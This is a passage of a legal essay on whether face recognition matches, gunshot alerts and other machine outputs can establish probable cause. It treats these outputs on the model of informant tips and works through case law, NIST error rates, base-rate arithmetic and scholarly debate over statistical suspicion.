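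Courts have scrutinized measuring instruments less closely. Nutter finds that they have seldom resisted a new device, and that for decades they have admitted breath tests and DNA results that judges did not fully understand. This is defensible for a breath test because a technician can check the machine against a sample of known strength. A similarity score measures no physical quantity, so a police department cannot calibrate it this way. Treating a face match as an instrument reading would also hide the examiner's role in it. Roth, in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, later warned that such tools may seem more reliable than they are because they look objective.

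The comparison with an eyewitness at least draws attention to the examiner. Courts trust a named eyewitness partly because she was present, and neither Coulson nor the software was. But the attention to procedure does carry over. In a properly run lineup, the police place one suspect among people they know to be innocent, so they can recognize a mistake when a witness picks one of the others. In a face search, the police do not know who in the gallery is innocent, so they cannot tell from the choice alone whether it is wrong.

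In *Reasonably Suspicious Algorithms*, Barrett compares predictive policing software with informants' tips, police profiles and an officer's judgement that an area has a lot of crime. She fears that courts will treat the software as interchangeable with these older methods and so weaken the standard for a stop. A profile describes a type of person, so it is weak evidence against any individual on its own. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed officers near the border to count a driver's apparent Mexican ancestry as one factor, but not to stop a car for that reason alone. A list of 243 face recognition candidates with no minimum similarity score is close to a profile of people who look somewhat like the thief, even though a face match seems more specific because it comes with a name. The police still need evidence that distinguishes one candidate from the rest.

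### Gunshot alerts

Much of the case law on machine alerts concerns ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that detects possible gunfire and estimates where it came from. A human reviewer listens to the recording and, if it sounds like a gunshot, sends an alert to the police. Most of these cases are about brief stops, and an alert that was enough for a stop might not be enough for an arrest.

In Peoria, Illinois, ShotSpotter reported two shots on North Ellis Street at 4:40 one morning in July 2018, and then three more. The dispatcher added that callers had seen cars leaving and a man running. About five and a half minutes after the first report, Officer Travis Ellefritz stopped the only car he could see on the street. Terrill Rickmon was in the passenger seat with a bullet wound in his leg, and a gun was under the seat. His criminal record barred him from having one.

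*United States v. Rickmon* is the clearest use of the informant rules for a machine output. The federal appeals court upheld the stop by two votes to one. Judge Flaum (2020) wrote that an alert was "analogous to an anonymous tipster" rather than comparable to an eyewitness or a known informant. He doubted that a single alert would justify a stop, but found the extra support he needed in the 911 calls, the empty street, the timing and the danger of gunfire.

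The calls were good corroboration that somebody had fired a gun, since callers and microphones had detected the shots independently. They were much weaker evidence linking Rickmon's car to the shooting, because nobody had described the car. In *Florida v. J.L.*, by contrast, the caller had identified a person but gave the police no reason to believe he was committing a crime. Chief Judge Wood, dissenting in *Rickmon*, pointed out that Officer Ellefritz admitted he would have stopped any car on the street. *Bang!*, a law review article on ShotSpotter, counts *Rickmon* among the cases in which courts deferred to the police after an officer's hunch proved correct.

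The facts were stronger in the Wisconsin case, *State of Wisconsin v. Avan Rondell Nimmer*. Two Milwaukee officers reached the scene within a minute of a ShotSpotter alert about four shots and saw only Nimmer. He doubled his walking pace, felt around at his left side and turned that side away from them. They stopped him and found a pistol. The State of Wisconsin (2021) argued in its brief that the court should weigh the alert "as a reliable tip". Justice Bradley (2022) upheld the stop on the totality of the circumstances. Nimmer's lawyer had conceded that ShotSpotter was reliable. An officer who had responded to over a thousand alerts called it "pretty accurate", but the opinion does not report how many of those alerts were correct.

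All the justices agreed that the stop was lawful, but they disagreed about why. According to FOX6's *Wisconsin Supreme Court backs arrest by officers responding to ShotSpotter*, three thought the main opinion relied too heavily on the alert. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW addresses use of ShotSpotter alert in assessing reasonableness of Terry stop* (2022) criticised another part of that opinion, in which three other justices accepted that police need less suspicion when the crime is more serious. On that view, a report of gunfire would lower the level of suspicion required as well as help police reach it.

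Pennsylvania's highest court declined to use the informant rules. Jamar Foster was sitting in a parked car in Pittsburgh at about 2 a.m. when an officer arrived, 10 to 15 seconds after a second gunfire alert. Foster got out and walked towards a house, and the officer ordered him back. Foster argued that an alert, like an anonymous tip, needs corroboration pointing to a particular person. The prosecution answered that a tip can be a malicious lie, whereas the technology has no human element. But human reviewers decide whether a noise is gunfire, and a source can be wrong without lying.

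Justice Dougherty (2026), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Jamar Foster*, upheld the stop for a five-justice majority. He thought that bringing in the anonymous tip framework "unnecessarily complicates" the question of whether all the circumstances together gave reasonable suspicion. But courts also judge tips on the totality of the circumstances, including how far they can trust the source. Dougherty did not have to consider how far to trust the alerts, because nobody disputed that they had correctly reported gunfire.

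Justice Donohue (2026), in dissent, also assumed that the shots were real, but found too little evidence connecting Foster with them. According to the officer, an alert is accurate to within 80 to 100 feet and takes 30 to 45 seconds to reach the police, which is enough time for a gunman to leave or an innocent driver to park. Her argument is stronger on this point, because a reliable report that shots came from a street is only weak evidence against a particular person on it.

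None of these courts had to decide how reliable the source was. Harris had not challenged Aldo's training at the first hearing. Rickmon complained that the Peoria police kept no record of false alerts, but did not pursue the point when a police witness testified. Nimmer conceded the issue, and the record in Foster's case contained no evidence on it. Nebraska's highest court did find ShotSpotter reliable in *State v. Hill* (2014), which Flaum cited without deciding whether he agreed.

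In *Commonwealth v. Lincoln Ford* (2022), the Massachusetts Appeals Court upheld a stop and frisk after an alert in Chelsea, reversing a judge who had found no reasonable suspicion. In *Commonwealth v. Rios* (2025), the state's highest court upheld Lee Manuel Rios's conviction for a 2015 murder in Springfield, according to the Hampden District Attorney's Office's *Supreme Judicial Court Upholds First-Degree Murder Conviction* (2025). Rios had sought a new trial because of the ShotSpotter evidence, claiming that his lawyer had been ineffective and that new evidence had come to light, but the court rejected both claims (Mazzone, *When Technology Testifies*, 2025). Because *Rios* was about a trial, it does not settle whether an alert counts as a tip when police make a stop or seek a warrant.

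### Plate readers and hash matches

In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a police camera misread one digit of Denise Green's licence plate and matched it to a stolen grey truck. Green was driving a dark red Lexus. Officers stopped her at gunpoint and handcuffed her before anyone properly compared her plate with the number in the alert. A lower court ruled for the city without a trial, but the federal appeals court reversed, holding that a jury could find the stop unreasonable. The judges asked whether a reasonable officer would have checked the plate first, which in practice requires corroboration, though they did not apply the rules for tips. An officer can confirm or rule out a plate match with one look, but an officer who looks again at a face match is only comparing two similar faces again.

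Hash matching is far more exact. A hash is a string of characters that software calculates from a digital file, and two different files are extremely unlikely to produce the same one by chance. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), Google found that two files in a Gmail account had the same hashes as images its employees had previously identified as child sexual abuse. Its report reached a Kentucky detective, who opened the files without a warrant. A federal appeals court held this lawful because Google had already carried out a private search and the match made the files' contents virtually certain.

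Although the report came through the CyberTipline, the court was deciding whether the detective needed a warrant to open the files, not whether an informant had given him probable cause. The match was also persuasive because a person had already looked at the original image and identified it, so the software only had to establish that the new file was an exact copy. Face recognition software has to compare different photographs, which can look very much alike without showing the same person.

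## Error rates and track records as a test of veracity

Courts trust an informant mainly because the informant's earlier tips were accurate. The closest equivalent for software is a measured error rate, which includes failures that an officer's count of accurate tips leaves out. But a program has several error rates, and one of them can be very low even when most of the people it flags are innocent.

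### False matches, missed matches and the threshold

The main independent tests of face recognition come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains what the tests measure. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between pictures of two different people that the program scores at or above the threshold. The missed-match rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them, and the hit rate is the share that do return them.

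Raising the threshold makes the program return fewer false matches but miss more of the people it should find. The false match rate and the miss rate are therefore each nearly useless alone. For example, a program that never returned anybody would have a false match rate of zero.

A false match rate describes one comparison, but a typical search compares the probe image with every face in the gallery. Suppose the culprit is not there. To return nobody, the program has to reject all N faces. If f is the false match rate, the chance that it returns at least one innocent person is

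1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

This is close to N × f as long as N × f is small. NIST gives the example of a casino that checks visitors against 500 known cheats, using a program with a false match rate of one in a million. Each honest visitor has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off an alarm. With 10,000 visitors a day, the staff can expect about five false alarms. Michigan's gallery was almost 100,000 times as large as the casino's.

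### How many of the people returned are the culprit

A magistrate needs to know how likely it is that a person the search returned is the culprit. That depends on four quantities: the chance p that the culprit is in the gallery, the hit rate h, the gallery size N and the false match rate f. An average search returns p·h culprits and N·f innocent people, so the share of returned candidates who are the culprit is

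p·h / (p·h + N·f)

Suppose that p is 0.5, h is 0.9 and f is one in ten million. Then p·h is 0.45. In a gallery of one million, N·f is 0.1, and the culprit makes up 0.45 / 0.55 of the candidates, or about 82 per cent. In a gallery of ten million, N·f is 1, and the share falls to 0.45 / 1.45, or about 31 per cent. The program is equally accurate in both cases. The table keeps h and f the same and varies the other two quantities:

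| Chance that the culprit is in the gallery | Gallery of 1 million | Gallery of 10 million | Gallery of 49 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 45% | 14% |
| 50% | 82% | 31% | 8% |
| 10% | 47% | 8% | 2% |

The last column uses the size of Michigan's gallery, although Michigan's search had no threshold.

An affidavit that mentioned only the false match rate would make the match seem almost certainly correct in all of these cases. Anyone who read it that way would be confusing the chance that an innocent person matches with the chance that a person who matches is innocent. The Supreme Court has never attached a percentage to probable cause, but a lead that is right 82 per cent of the time clearly deserves more weight than one that is right 8 per cent of the time. A magistrate cannot tell them apart without knowing the size of the gallery and having some idea of p.

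Nobody knows p for a particular crime, though a department could estimate it from solved cases. A bigger gallery is more likely to include the culprit, which partly offsets the extra lookalikes. In the table, however, enlarging the gallery from one million faces to ten million lowers the share from 82 to 45 per cent even if p rises from 50 to 90 per cent.

These shares are averages over all the candidates from many searches, but an officer may have only one name. If a search with p at 0.5 returned exactly one person, the chance that he is the culprit would be about 89 per cent with the smaller gallery and 45 per cent with the larger. Both figures are higher than the averages because they exclude searches that return several people, at most one of whom is the culprit.

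The formula also assumes that every comparison carries an independent risk of error. NIST warns that some programs do not search this way, and that their false alarms stay roughly constant as the gallery grows. Testers usually measure the false match rate on pairs of people of similar age, sex and ethnicity. False matches between different groups are often 10 to 100 times rarer, so applying the measured rate to a whole mixed gallery overstates the risk of a false match.

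A very strict threshold removes most strangers but may still leave close relatives, such as the culprit's brother. Patrick Grother, who works on NIST's tests, points out that about 0.7 per cent of Americans have an identical twin, and his *Face Recognition* (2026) lists twins and siblings among the causes of high scores for the wrong person. For these reasons, the formula is a rough guide, and a test of the system itself at its actual gallery size would be better evidence.

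### When the system always returns somebody

The formula does not apply to searches like Michigan's, which return a fixed number of candidates. According to NIST, police searches have historically worked this way, and their false alarm rate is 100 per cent when the culprit is not in the gallery. If Michigan's list of 243 candidates included the culprit in 45 per cent of searches, the rate in the example above, only about one candidate in 540 would be the culprit.

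Looking only at the top-ranked candidate would not solve the problem, because that candidate is the culprit only if the culprit is in the gallery and ranked first. With p at 0.5, even a perfect program would be right half the time, because it also returns a candidate in the half of searches where the culprit is not in the gallery. Better software cannot raise the share of correct top-ranked candidates above p. It may make the mistakes more convincing, since a good program searching a large gallery will find a closer lookalike. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and Dhar, 2026) found that larger galleries made witnesses in a later lineup more likely to pick the wrong person, and more confident when they did.

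When a program returns a fixed-length list of candidates, only the examiner can decide that the culprit is not on it. Grother therefore treats the program and its human reviewer as one system with a combined false alarm rate. Jennifer Coulson chose Robert Williams from such a list, so the program's test results alone could not have established the veracity of that lead. A court would also have needed a record of how often Coulson, or examiners like her, correctly rejected every candidate on a list.

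A threshold helps only if the police keep to it. Grother gives an illustrative example in which someone using Clearview AI's face search sets a threshold of 45, gets no results, lowers it to 42 and gets two leads. The empty first search is some reason to think that the culprit is not in the gallery, but a magistrate who sees only the second search will not know about the first.

### How good current programs are

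The best programs now make very few errors when the person is in the gallery and the picture is good. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* (February 2023) reported that a program from the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88 per cent of faces in a test with 12 million mugshots. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives NEC's missed-match rate as 0.15 per cent at a fixed false positive rate. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot identification tests, including one with a gallery of 12 million people. It also said it had cut its errors in searches of border photographs by more than 40 per cent since its 2025 entry.

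Face recognition programs also tolerate much worse pictures than they used to. Grother put his 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people and had ten programs search for it using other photographs of him. They ranked the portrait first, with a high score, when the photograph showed him in shadow, with his head tilted 40 or 55 degrees, or in full profile. He presents three photographs as still difficult. One returned the portrait in first place but as a weak match. With another, only one program found the portrait, in 15th place. With the last, the portrait did not appear in the top 50.

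Grother says a search will succeed every time if the program is a recent leading one, the person is in the gallery, the gallery picture is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and the image's quality problems are limited. He adds exceptions, such as twins and partly hidden faces. Police searches often fail to meet at least one of these conditions, and the police cannot check whether the culprit is in the gallery until they know who the culprit is.

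The age of the program matters a lot. Grother compared two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Programs from 2024 and 2025 gave scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach. A 2014 NEC program failed to match the pictures, giving a score that about one in 500 pairs of different people would reach. When Michigan searched for the Shinola thief in 2019, it used an NEC program from about 2011, so NEC's 2024 results are not evidence of that program's reliability.

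Old gallery pictures also cause errors, especially for people photographed as children. In a test of a 2024 Clearview program with 1.6 million faces in the gallery, searches ten years later missed 15.5 per cent of females and 22.3 per cent of males whose gallery pictures dated from their early teens. Accuracy was highest for people between 30 and 60.

The usual accuracy figures for mugshots are also a poor guide to accuracy on security camera frames. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) cautioned that its low error rates came from mostly excellent pictures of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Very small faces can cause false matches as well as missed ones. Grother shows a face of 32 by 24 pixels that scored high against a picture of someone else. The thief's face in the Williams case measured about 43 by 44 pixels.

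### Testing faces in police-quality pictures

Researchers seldom have thousands of poor-quality surveillance pictures of people whose identities they know, so Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) generated 50,000 artificial faces for *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*. Software labelled each face by apparent race, sex and age, and the researchers removed the children's faces. They drew a gallery of 167 faces and ran 167 searches against it, 83 for faces in the gallery and 84 for faces that were not. They repeated this 256 times with new samples.

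Before searching, the researchers degraded each probe image in one of five ways, by changing its contrast, brightness, head angle, motion blur or resolution. The lowest resolution was 1 per cent of the original scale. They used ArcFace, an open-source recognition model, at the threshold its developers recommended, and had it process images even when it could not detect a face.

Missed matches increased as the pictures got worse, especially with blur and low resolution. False positives generally decreased and were most common when the image was close to its original quality, although low contrast or too much brightness could also produce many. The highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest missed-match rate. According to the researchers, a clear picture raises the scores of lookalikes as well as those of true matches, while degrading the picture lowers both, so fewer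 strangers reach the threshold.

This result offers little reassurance about a search like Michigan's. A poor image protects strangers only if low scores keep them off the list, and a system without a threshold returns its full list whatever the scores. Merino and colleagues also warn that serious blur or very low resolution can increase false positives, and Grother's tiny face is an example. NIST says that poor quality may raise or lower false positives depending on the program, and that researchers have not yet worked out the pattern. A magistrate therefore cannot assume that blur makes a match more or less reliable unless that program has been tested on similar pictures.

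The experiment's biggest limitation is its small gallery of 167 faces. Michigan's gallery was nearly 300,000 times larger, so a false match rate too low to show up in the experiment could still produce many wrong names there. The researchers also changed only one feature of each picture at a time, whereas the Shinola image was small, dark and taken at an angle.

Cuellar and colleagues found that false positives tended to be highest for Black people, particularly Black women, and were often lowest for white men. Asian and Black women generally had more missed matches. As image quality fell, the gaps in false positives narrowed and the gaps in missed matches widened. But some of these differences could come from the artificial faces. The researchers acknowledge that their generator may not vary them enough. If it made Black women look more alike than they really do, the recognition program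 would confuse them more often.

### Differences between groups of people

Tests on photographs of real people also show large differences in error rates between groups. NIST (2019) found higher false match rates for women, people from East Asia and Africa, and the old and the very young, although not every program showed these patterns. It also found that in gallery searches, the programs that treated groups most equally were among the most accurate.

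Since then, some developers have reduced the differences, and NIST now publishes results for each program by sex and region of birth. According to NIST's December 2025 summary, the error rates of leading programs generally still differ between groups, with much larger gaps in false positives than in missed matches. The gaps also vary by program. One program produced false positives about 200 times as often in searches for East Asian women as in searches for East European women, while in another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

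For these tests, NIST searched a gallery of about 350,000 people with high-quality photographs like those in visa applications. One program, using the same threshold for everyone, returned a false positive in about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women and 1 in 1,300 for East European men. Part of this 80-fold gap arose because the gallery held about five and a half times as many East Asian women as East European men, which gave the program more chances to confuse them. After adjusting for this, the false positive rate per comparison was still roughly fifteen times higher for East Asian women, which reflects how poorly the program tells them apart. Poor photography cannot explain the remaining difference, because the images used to search the gallery were also good.

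An average error rate can therefore understate the risk to a particular suspect. In the formula, a tenfold increase in f has the same effect as a tenfold increase in N. If the false match rate for the suspect's group is ten times the advertised rate, a lead from a gallery of one million that seemed 82 per cent likely to be right is only 31 per cent likely to be right. This assumes that most of the gallery belongs to the same group, and the effect is smaller in a mixed gallery. NIST advises agencies to choose a threshold that keeps false positives acceptably low for the worst-affected group. Such a threshold protects innocent people in that group, but it also misses more culprits in every group.

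### Which record should count

Vendors have the most information about their programs and the strongest motive to present it favourably. Idemia's 2026 announcement shows how they can use even independent tests selectively. The company says it came first in "most of the tested scenarios" and was in the top tier for fairness. Neither a ranking nor a 40 per cent reduction in errors shows how often a program is still wrong. A vendor's own trials deserve even less weight, because the vendor chooses the pictures. NIST warns that developers often calibrate their thresholds on internal tests, where the mix of people may differ from the people an agency will search.

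NIST's tests are much better evidence. The agency runs every program on the same pictures, which developers have not seen. It does not certify products, so a good ranking is not like the certificate that supported the drug dog's alert in *Florida v. Harris*. It also tests prototypes that developers submit, and a police department may be running different software. Biometric Update's *Iris biometric verification palm prints tests and cheat sheets coming from NIST* says that the agency was preparing a report on this gap. To rely on NIST's results, the police would have to show that their version, settings and type of image resembled those NIST had tested.

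The outcomes of a department's own searches would in principle come closest to an informant's record, because they would reflect its real cameras, gallery and examiners. But departments seldom keep such records. Besides arrests and convictions, a useful record would include searches that produced no lead, leads that detectives ruled out and cases that nobody solved. Even then, the police would rarely learn when a search had missed a culprit who was in the gallery. Counts of known wrongful arrests can't provide an error rate either, because nobody knows how many searches they came from or how many mistakes remain undiscovered.

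Field records are still worth having, as the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters shows. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, found that the system had produced thousands of false positives. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, regulators noted higher false positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. A laboratory ranking of the software could not have revealed how well it worked in particular shops.

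Without records, people rely on impressions. The ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in an Ohio case with two other groups, quotes a former Detroit police chief's remark in 2020 that facial recognition would misidentify people 96 per cent of the time if officers used nothing else. That was an estimate, and the brief does not cite a count of cases, but the figure is compatible with a hit rate above 99 per cent. With a gallery of 49 million and a false match rate of one in ten million, 96 per cent of the candidates from a program with a perfect hit rate would be wrong if the culprit was in the gallery about a fifth of the time. The brief's claim that the technology is "inherently unreliable" is less well supported, and relies partly on tests from several years ago. A current program can be very reliable with a strict threshold and a clear image,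 although police often search under other conditions.

A department could avoid many of the problems of field records by running its own tests. NIST recommends running large batches of searches on the system an agency actually uses. The test images should include people who are in the gallery and people who are not, and their quality should be as poor as in real cases. If examiners also reviewed the results without knowing the answers, the department would learn how often its whole process identifies the wrong person, which would be better evidence of veracity than most informants can offer.

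### The comparison with other kinds of evidence

Defenders of face recognition can reply that critics hold it to a standard that ordinary evidence does not meet. Cuellar and colleagues cite false positive rates of one in a million for face recognition on good images, one in a thousand for fingerprint comparison and about one in a hundred for firearm comparison, but note that critics have questioned the methods of these studies. They also argue that face recognition was more accurate than many traditional forensic methods even in the worst conditions they tested. It seems inconsistent for courts to accept those forensic methods but reject a more accurate one.

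The face recognition figure, however, comes from tests that compared one pair of pictures at a time. At one false match per million comparisons, a search of 1,000 people has about a one in a thousand chance of wrongly returning somebody, which is no better than the fingerprint figure. A search of ten million people would return about ten innocent people. A fingerprint examiner who compares a mark with one suspect's prints does not face this problem, but searching a large fingerprint database would increase the chance of error in the same way.

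The reply is stronger when programs are compared with eyewitnesses. People are poor at recognising strangers, and Grother thinks current programs are far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially people who are tired, rushed or untrained. He thinks people may still do better with faces they know well, with twins, or when a small feature that appears in only one picture rules out a match. A magistrate who would accept an identification from a witness who briefly glimpsed a stranger has little reason to dismiss a high-scoring match from a current program working on a clear photograph.

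The two sources still choose from very different numbers of people. A witness at a traditional lineup looks at about six faces, including that of a person the police already have some reason to suspect. A face search considers millions of people against whom there is no other evidence, so even if it compares faces more accurately than the witness, it has many more chances to pick an innocent person.

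## Basis of knowledge and the demand for an explanation

An informant with an excellent record may still be passing on gossip, so courts also ask how he knows what he reports. If a magistrate asks the same question about software, the police can describe the search, including the picture they used, what the program compared it with and what it returned. They can also try to give a reason for suspecting this person rather than somebody else. Even a complete description of the search may not contain such a reason, and several legal scholars argue that probable cause requires one.

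### What a record of the search would show

Under *Spinelli*, a very detailed tip can make up for a missing explanation of how the informant knows, but the detail in a face recognition match can't. A match can come with a full name, a date of birth and an address even if the probe image was a blur, because those details come from the gallery's records. They don't show how much of the thief's face was visible in the image.

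The way courts treat drug dogs is a more useful comparison. Kiel Brennan-Marquez's *Plausible Cause* (2017) finds that since *Florida v. Harris* lower courts have usually looked first at how the dog performs in controlled tests and then at the conditions of the particular alert. In 2016 a federal court in Arkansas found a well-trained dog's alert unreliable, mostly because of sweltering heat and unfamiliar circumstances. In a dispute over $100,120 in cash, a federal appeals court reversed a ruling for the government because the dog might have reacted to the money itself and not to traces of drugs on it. For a face search, error rates correspond to the controlled tests, and the details of the search to the conditions of the alert.

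Suppose that a detective wants to arrest a man called John Doe for burglary. He could write, much as Detective Bussa did, that face recognition produced a hit. Or he could write this invented affidavit:

> A camera in the Elm Street pharmacy recorded the burglar on March 4. In the clearest frame he has turned his head to the left, and a scarf covers his chin. The county's analyst brightened the frame and made no other changes. She used version 4 of the program to search 2 million photographs of people arrested in the county. The program returned nobody at the usual threshold of 0.95. She lowered the threshold to 0.90, and it returned four people. The man with the highest score, 0.93, was in prison on March 4. John Doe came second, with 0.91. The analyst chose him over the other two because of the shape of his ear.

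Both versions are truthful, but the longer one tells the magistrate much more:

| Detail | What the magistrate could learn |
|---|---|
| Probe image | The analyst could compare only part of the face, seen at an angle |
| Editing | Brightening adds no features. If she had drawn in the hidden chin, the program would have searched partly for her guess |
| Gallery | A burglar whom the county has never arrested could not appear |
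| Software version | Somebody can check whether anyone has tested this version on similar pictures |
| Threshold | The usual search found nobody, which is some reason to think the burglar is not in the gallery |
| Score | 0.91 means little until somebody says how often strangers score that high |
| Rank and other candidates | A man who could not have been the burglar scored higher than Doe |

The most damaging detail is that the program rated the prisoner, who has a perfect alibi, as more like the burglar than Doe was. Excluding him leaves three candidates, at most one of whom is the burglar. If nothing distinguished them, Doe's chance of being the burglar would be no more than one in three, and probably less, because the burglar may not be in the gallery at all. Suppose tests show that strangers score at least 0.90 in one comparison in a million. A search of 2 million photographs would then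 return about two innocent people on average, so a list of four is not much longer than chance would produce. The shape of an ear may be some evidence, but the magistrate would need to know how well this analyst, or others like her, can judge ears in blurred pictures.

None of this requires anyone to explain how the program calculates a score. The police or their analysts normally have these details or can get them by repeating the search. In Robert Williams's case, the state police had most of them, but the magistrate learned none of them.

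### When a success rate is the only reason

A magistrate who wants to know why a face match led the police to suspect a man can at least look at the two pictures. Other software may give the magistrate nothing comparable to examine. Brennan-Marquez imagines a "Contraband Detector" that uses more than a hundred variables to find homes likely to contain illegal weapons and is right about 80 per cent of the time. It displays the address of a New York apartment, and the police apply for a search warrant. They don't know which variables produced the result, so they can give the judge only the tool's success rate.

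An 80 per cent chance seems more than enough for what *Gates* called "a fair probability". Brennan-Marquez thinks the judge should refuse anyway. His argument has three premises:

1. Probable cause requires a plausible account of wrongdoing, one that stands up against the best innocent explanation of the same facts.
2. A judge can make that comparison only with facts that are known, that somebody can trace to the conclusion, and that are rich enough to suggest other explanations.
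3. The Contraband Detector supplies no such facts.

Knowing the facts is not always enough to judge probable cause. In another of his examples, a home uses ten times the normal amount of electricity, and 80 per cent of such homes have turned out to be used to make drugs. The reasoning is easy to follow, but the occupant may be running a computer server, and the judge cannot weigh that possibility against drug manufacturing from electricity use alone.

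Brennan-Marquez bases the first premise on his reading of Supreme Court cases. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police with a warrant to search a tavern for heroin also searched the customers and found heroin on one of them, Ybarra. The Court held the search of Ybarra unlawful because the officers knew nothing about him except that he was there. Brennan-Marquez believes the result would have been the same if a study had shown that 51 per cent of the tavern's afternoon customers were involved with drugs. Nobody showed the Court such a study, so this is a guess.

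*United States v. Sokolow* (1989) is better support. Andrew Sokolow had spent more than 20 hours on planes for a two-day visit to Miami. He had paid $2,100 for two tickets from a roll of $20 bills, checked no luggage and apparently used a false name. The Court accepted that each fact could be innocent but found that together they justified a brief stop. At oral argument, Justice Stevens asked what would happen if the trip had fallen on the weekend of the Super Bowl, American football's championship game. That additional fact could have made the innocent explanation better than the suspicious one.

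Brennan-Marquez would insist on explanations even where they made the police less accurate, because judges have to check more than accuracy. Many people would object if the Contraband Detector relied heavily on race, religion or membership of a political group, however often it found weapons. He also expects officers to be more careful when they know they will have to explain themselves.

An explanation can be easy to follow and still be wrong. New York police officers often justified stopping and frisking people by citing "furtive movements", and in a 2013 ruling against the city, a federal judge found that only 6 per cent of the stops led to arrests. Brennan-Marquez answers that the low figure helped expose those reasons as empty, but that answer relies on statistics to judge explanations. The warrant request for Williams also contained a coherent story, in which the software picked him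 out and then a witness did too. Requiring a plausible story would not have stopped that arrest unless the judge had also asked about the facts behind it. Brennan-Marquez leaves open whether probable cause requires any minimum likelihood, and without one, a judge could approve a coherent story that is probably false.

Andrew Selbst (2017), in *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, replies that the Contraband Detector is unrealistic. The police could ask its engineers where the training data came from and what assumptions they had made. Even if nobody can follow the program's calculations, testers can change one input at a time and see how the result changes. They can test whether race matters by varying it and holding everything else constant, with some allowance for variables correlated with race.

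Selbst's main premise is that a demand for an explanation makes sense only if it specifies the question to be answered. He thinks the Fourth Amendment has never required a source to explain fully how it gets from its information to its conclusion. In *Sokolow*, the officers did not have to show why those facts indicate drug trafficking. The Court judged that the facts were sufficient when taken together, which is roughly how a program treats its inputs. A good program would also have used other facts about the home with the high electricity bill, so its estimate would already allow for many innocent explanations. Selbst wants judges to stay involved mainly because a person may notice something the program was never given, such as the date of the Super Bowl.

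He applies the same reasoning to anonymous tips, arguing that in *Florida v. J.L.* and *Alabama v. White* the Court wanted signs of reliability, not the whole history of the tip. For software, he proposes testing past accuracy and giving auditors access that trade secrecy cannot block. His argument fits *White*, where the caller never explained how he or she knew about the cocaine. It fits *J.L.* less well, because Justice Ginsburg counted the same omission against the tip. Accuracy tests and audits bear mostly on veracity. They do not show what a particular prediction rests on, which is what a judge needs to learn when asking about basis of knowledge.

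Selbst nearly fills this gap with a second imaginary device, the "Kontraband Detektor", which shows the judge its inputs as well as the probability. That would satisfy much of Brennan-Marquez's second premise. The two would still disagree about a judge who sees six odd facts and a high probability but cannot understand why those facts suggest a crime. Brennan-Marquez sees that as a reason to refuse the warrant. Selbst thinks the judge's intuition is a useful check for missing information, but he thinks it relies on much the same kind of correlation as the software and is not a better kind of reasoning.

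### Suspecting a person because of an average

Courts require "individualized suspicion", evidence that points to the particular person the police want to stop, search or arrest. *Ybarra* is a standard authority for this requirement. Berman (2020), in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, asks whether a statistic can ever meet it. In her example, an officer stops a car that rolled through a stoplight and enters its licence plate in her computer. A model that is "accurate 80 percent of the time" predicts that the car is carrying drugs. The officer opens the trunk and finds them.

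If the model classifies 80 per cent of all cars correctly, and one car in a hundred carries drugs, only about 4 per cent of the cars it flags will contain any. Berman would reject the search even if 80 per cent of flagged cars contained drugs, because she thinks no level of statistical likelihood is enough by itself.

Her first premise is that individualized suspicion has purposes besides avoiding mistakes. It also protects people's dignity and autonomy, and gives them a fair chance to contest what the government does to them. Her second premise is that a statistic cannot serve those purposes, because it does not show why the police should search this person rather than another. A driver can dispute an officer's claim to have smelled marijuana much more easily than membership in a group in which four out of five people are guilty.

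She illustrates the difference with a well-known puzzle about a blue bus that forces a driver off the road and leaves. One company owns 80 per cent of the city's blue buses, but courts would not hold it liable on that fact alone. Suppose instead that an eyewitness, in conditions where witnesses are right 80 per cent of the time, says the bus belonged to that company. If the witness is wrong, people will want an explanation, such as darkness or forgotten glasses. If the inference from market share is wrong, there is nothing to explain, because one accident in five would involve another company's bus.

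The philosopher and legal scholar Frederick Schauer denies that purely individual evidence exists. A town that bans pit bulls is generalizing about a breed, but a town that bans dogs that have bitten someone is generalizing too, since some of those dogs will never bite again. Berman accepts this up to a point, but replies that a rule about biting at least depends on what the dog has done.

In *Hassle*, Bambauer also attacks the rule that police may not rely on purely probabilistic evidence. She would compare how often a type of search finds evidence with the burden it puts on innocent people. In her version of an example by Orin Kerr, a reliable study finds illegal drugs in 60 per cent of Harvard's dormitory rooms. A judge would refuse a warrant for any one room, since nothing distinguishes it from the rest. Bambauer thinks such searches could have a benefit, because minor drug laws are seldom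 enforced in elite communities.

The most serious objection to Berman arises from her concern for innocent people. Suppose ordinary affidavits are right half the time and a tool is right 80 per cent of the time. In a hundred searches based on each, the police would disturb 50 innocent households using the affidavits and 20 using the tool. Berman's rule would permit the first set of searches and forbid the second. The 50 households could read an officer's reasons, but many would probably rather not have been searched.

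One of Berman's sources also weakens her argument. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 85 per cent of a city's taxis were green and 15 per cent were blue. A witness who was right 80 per cent of the time in tests said that the taxi in an accident was blue. The correct probability that it was blue is 41 per cent, but participants said 80. Berman cites the result as evidence that people reason through stories instead of statistics. It also shows how badly people can misjudge a probability when they rely on a believable witness.

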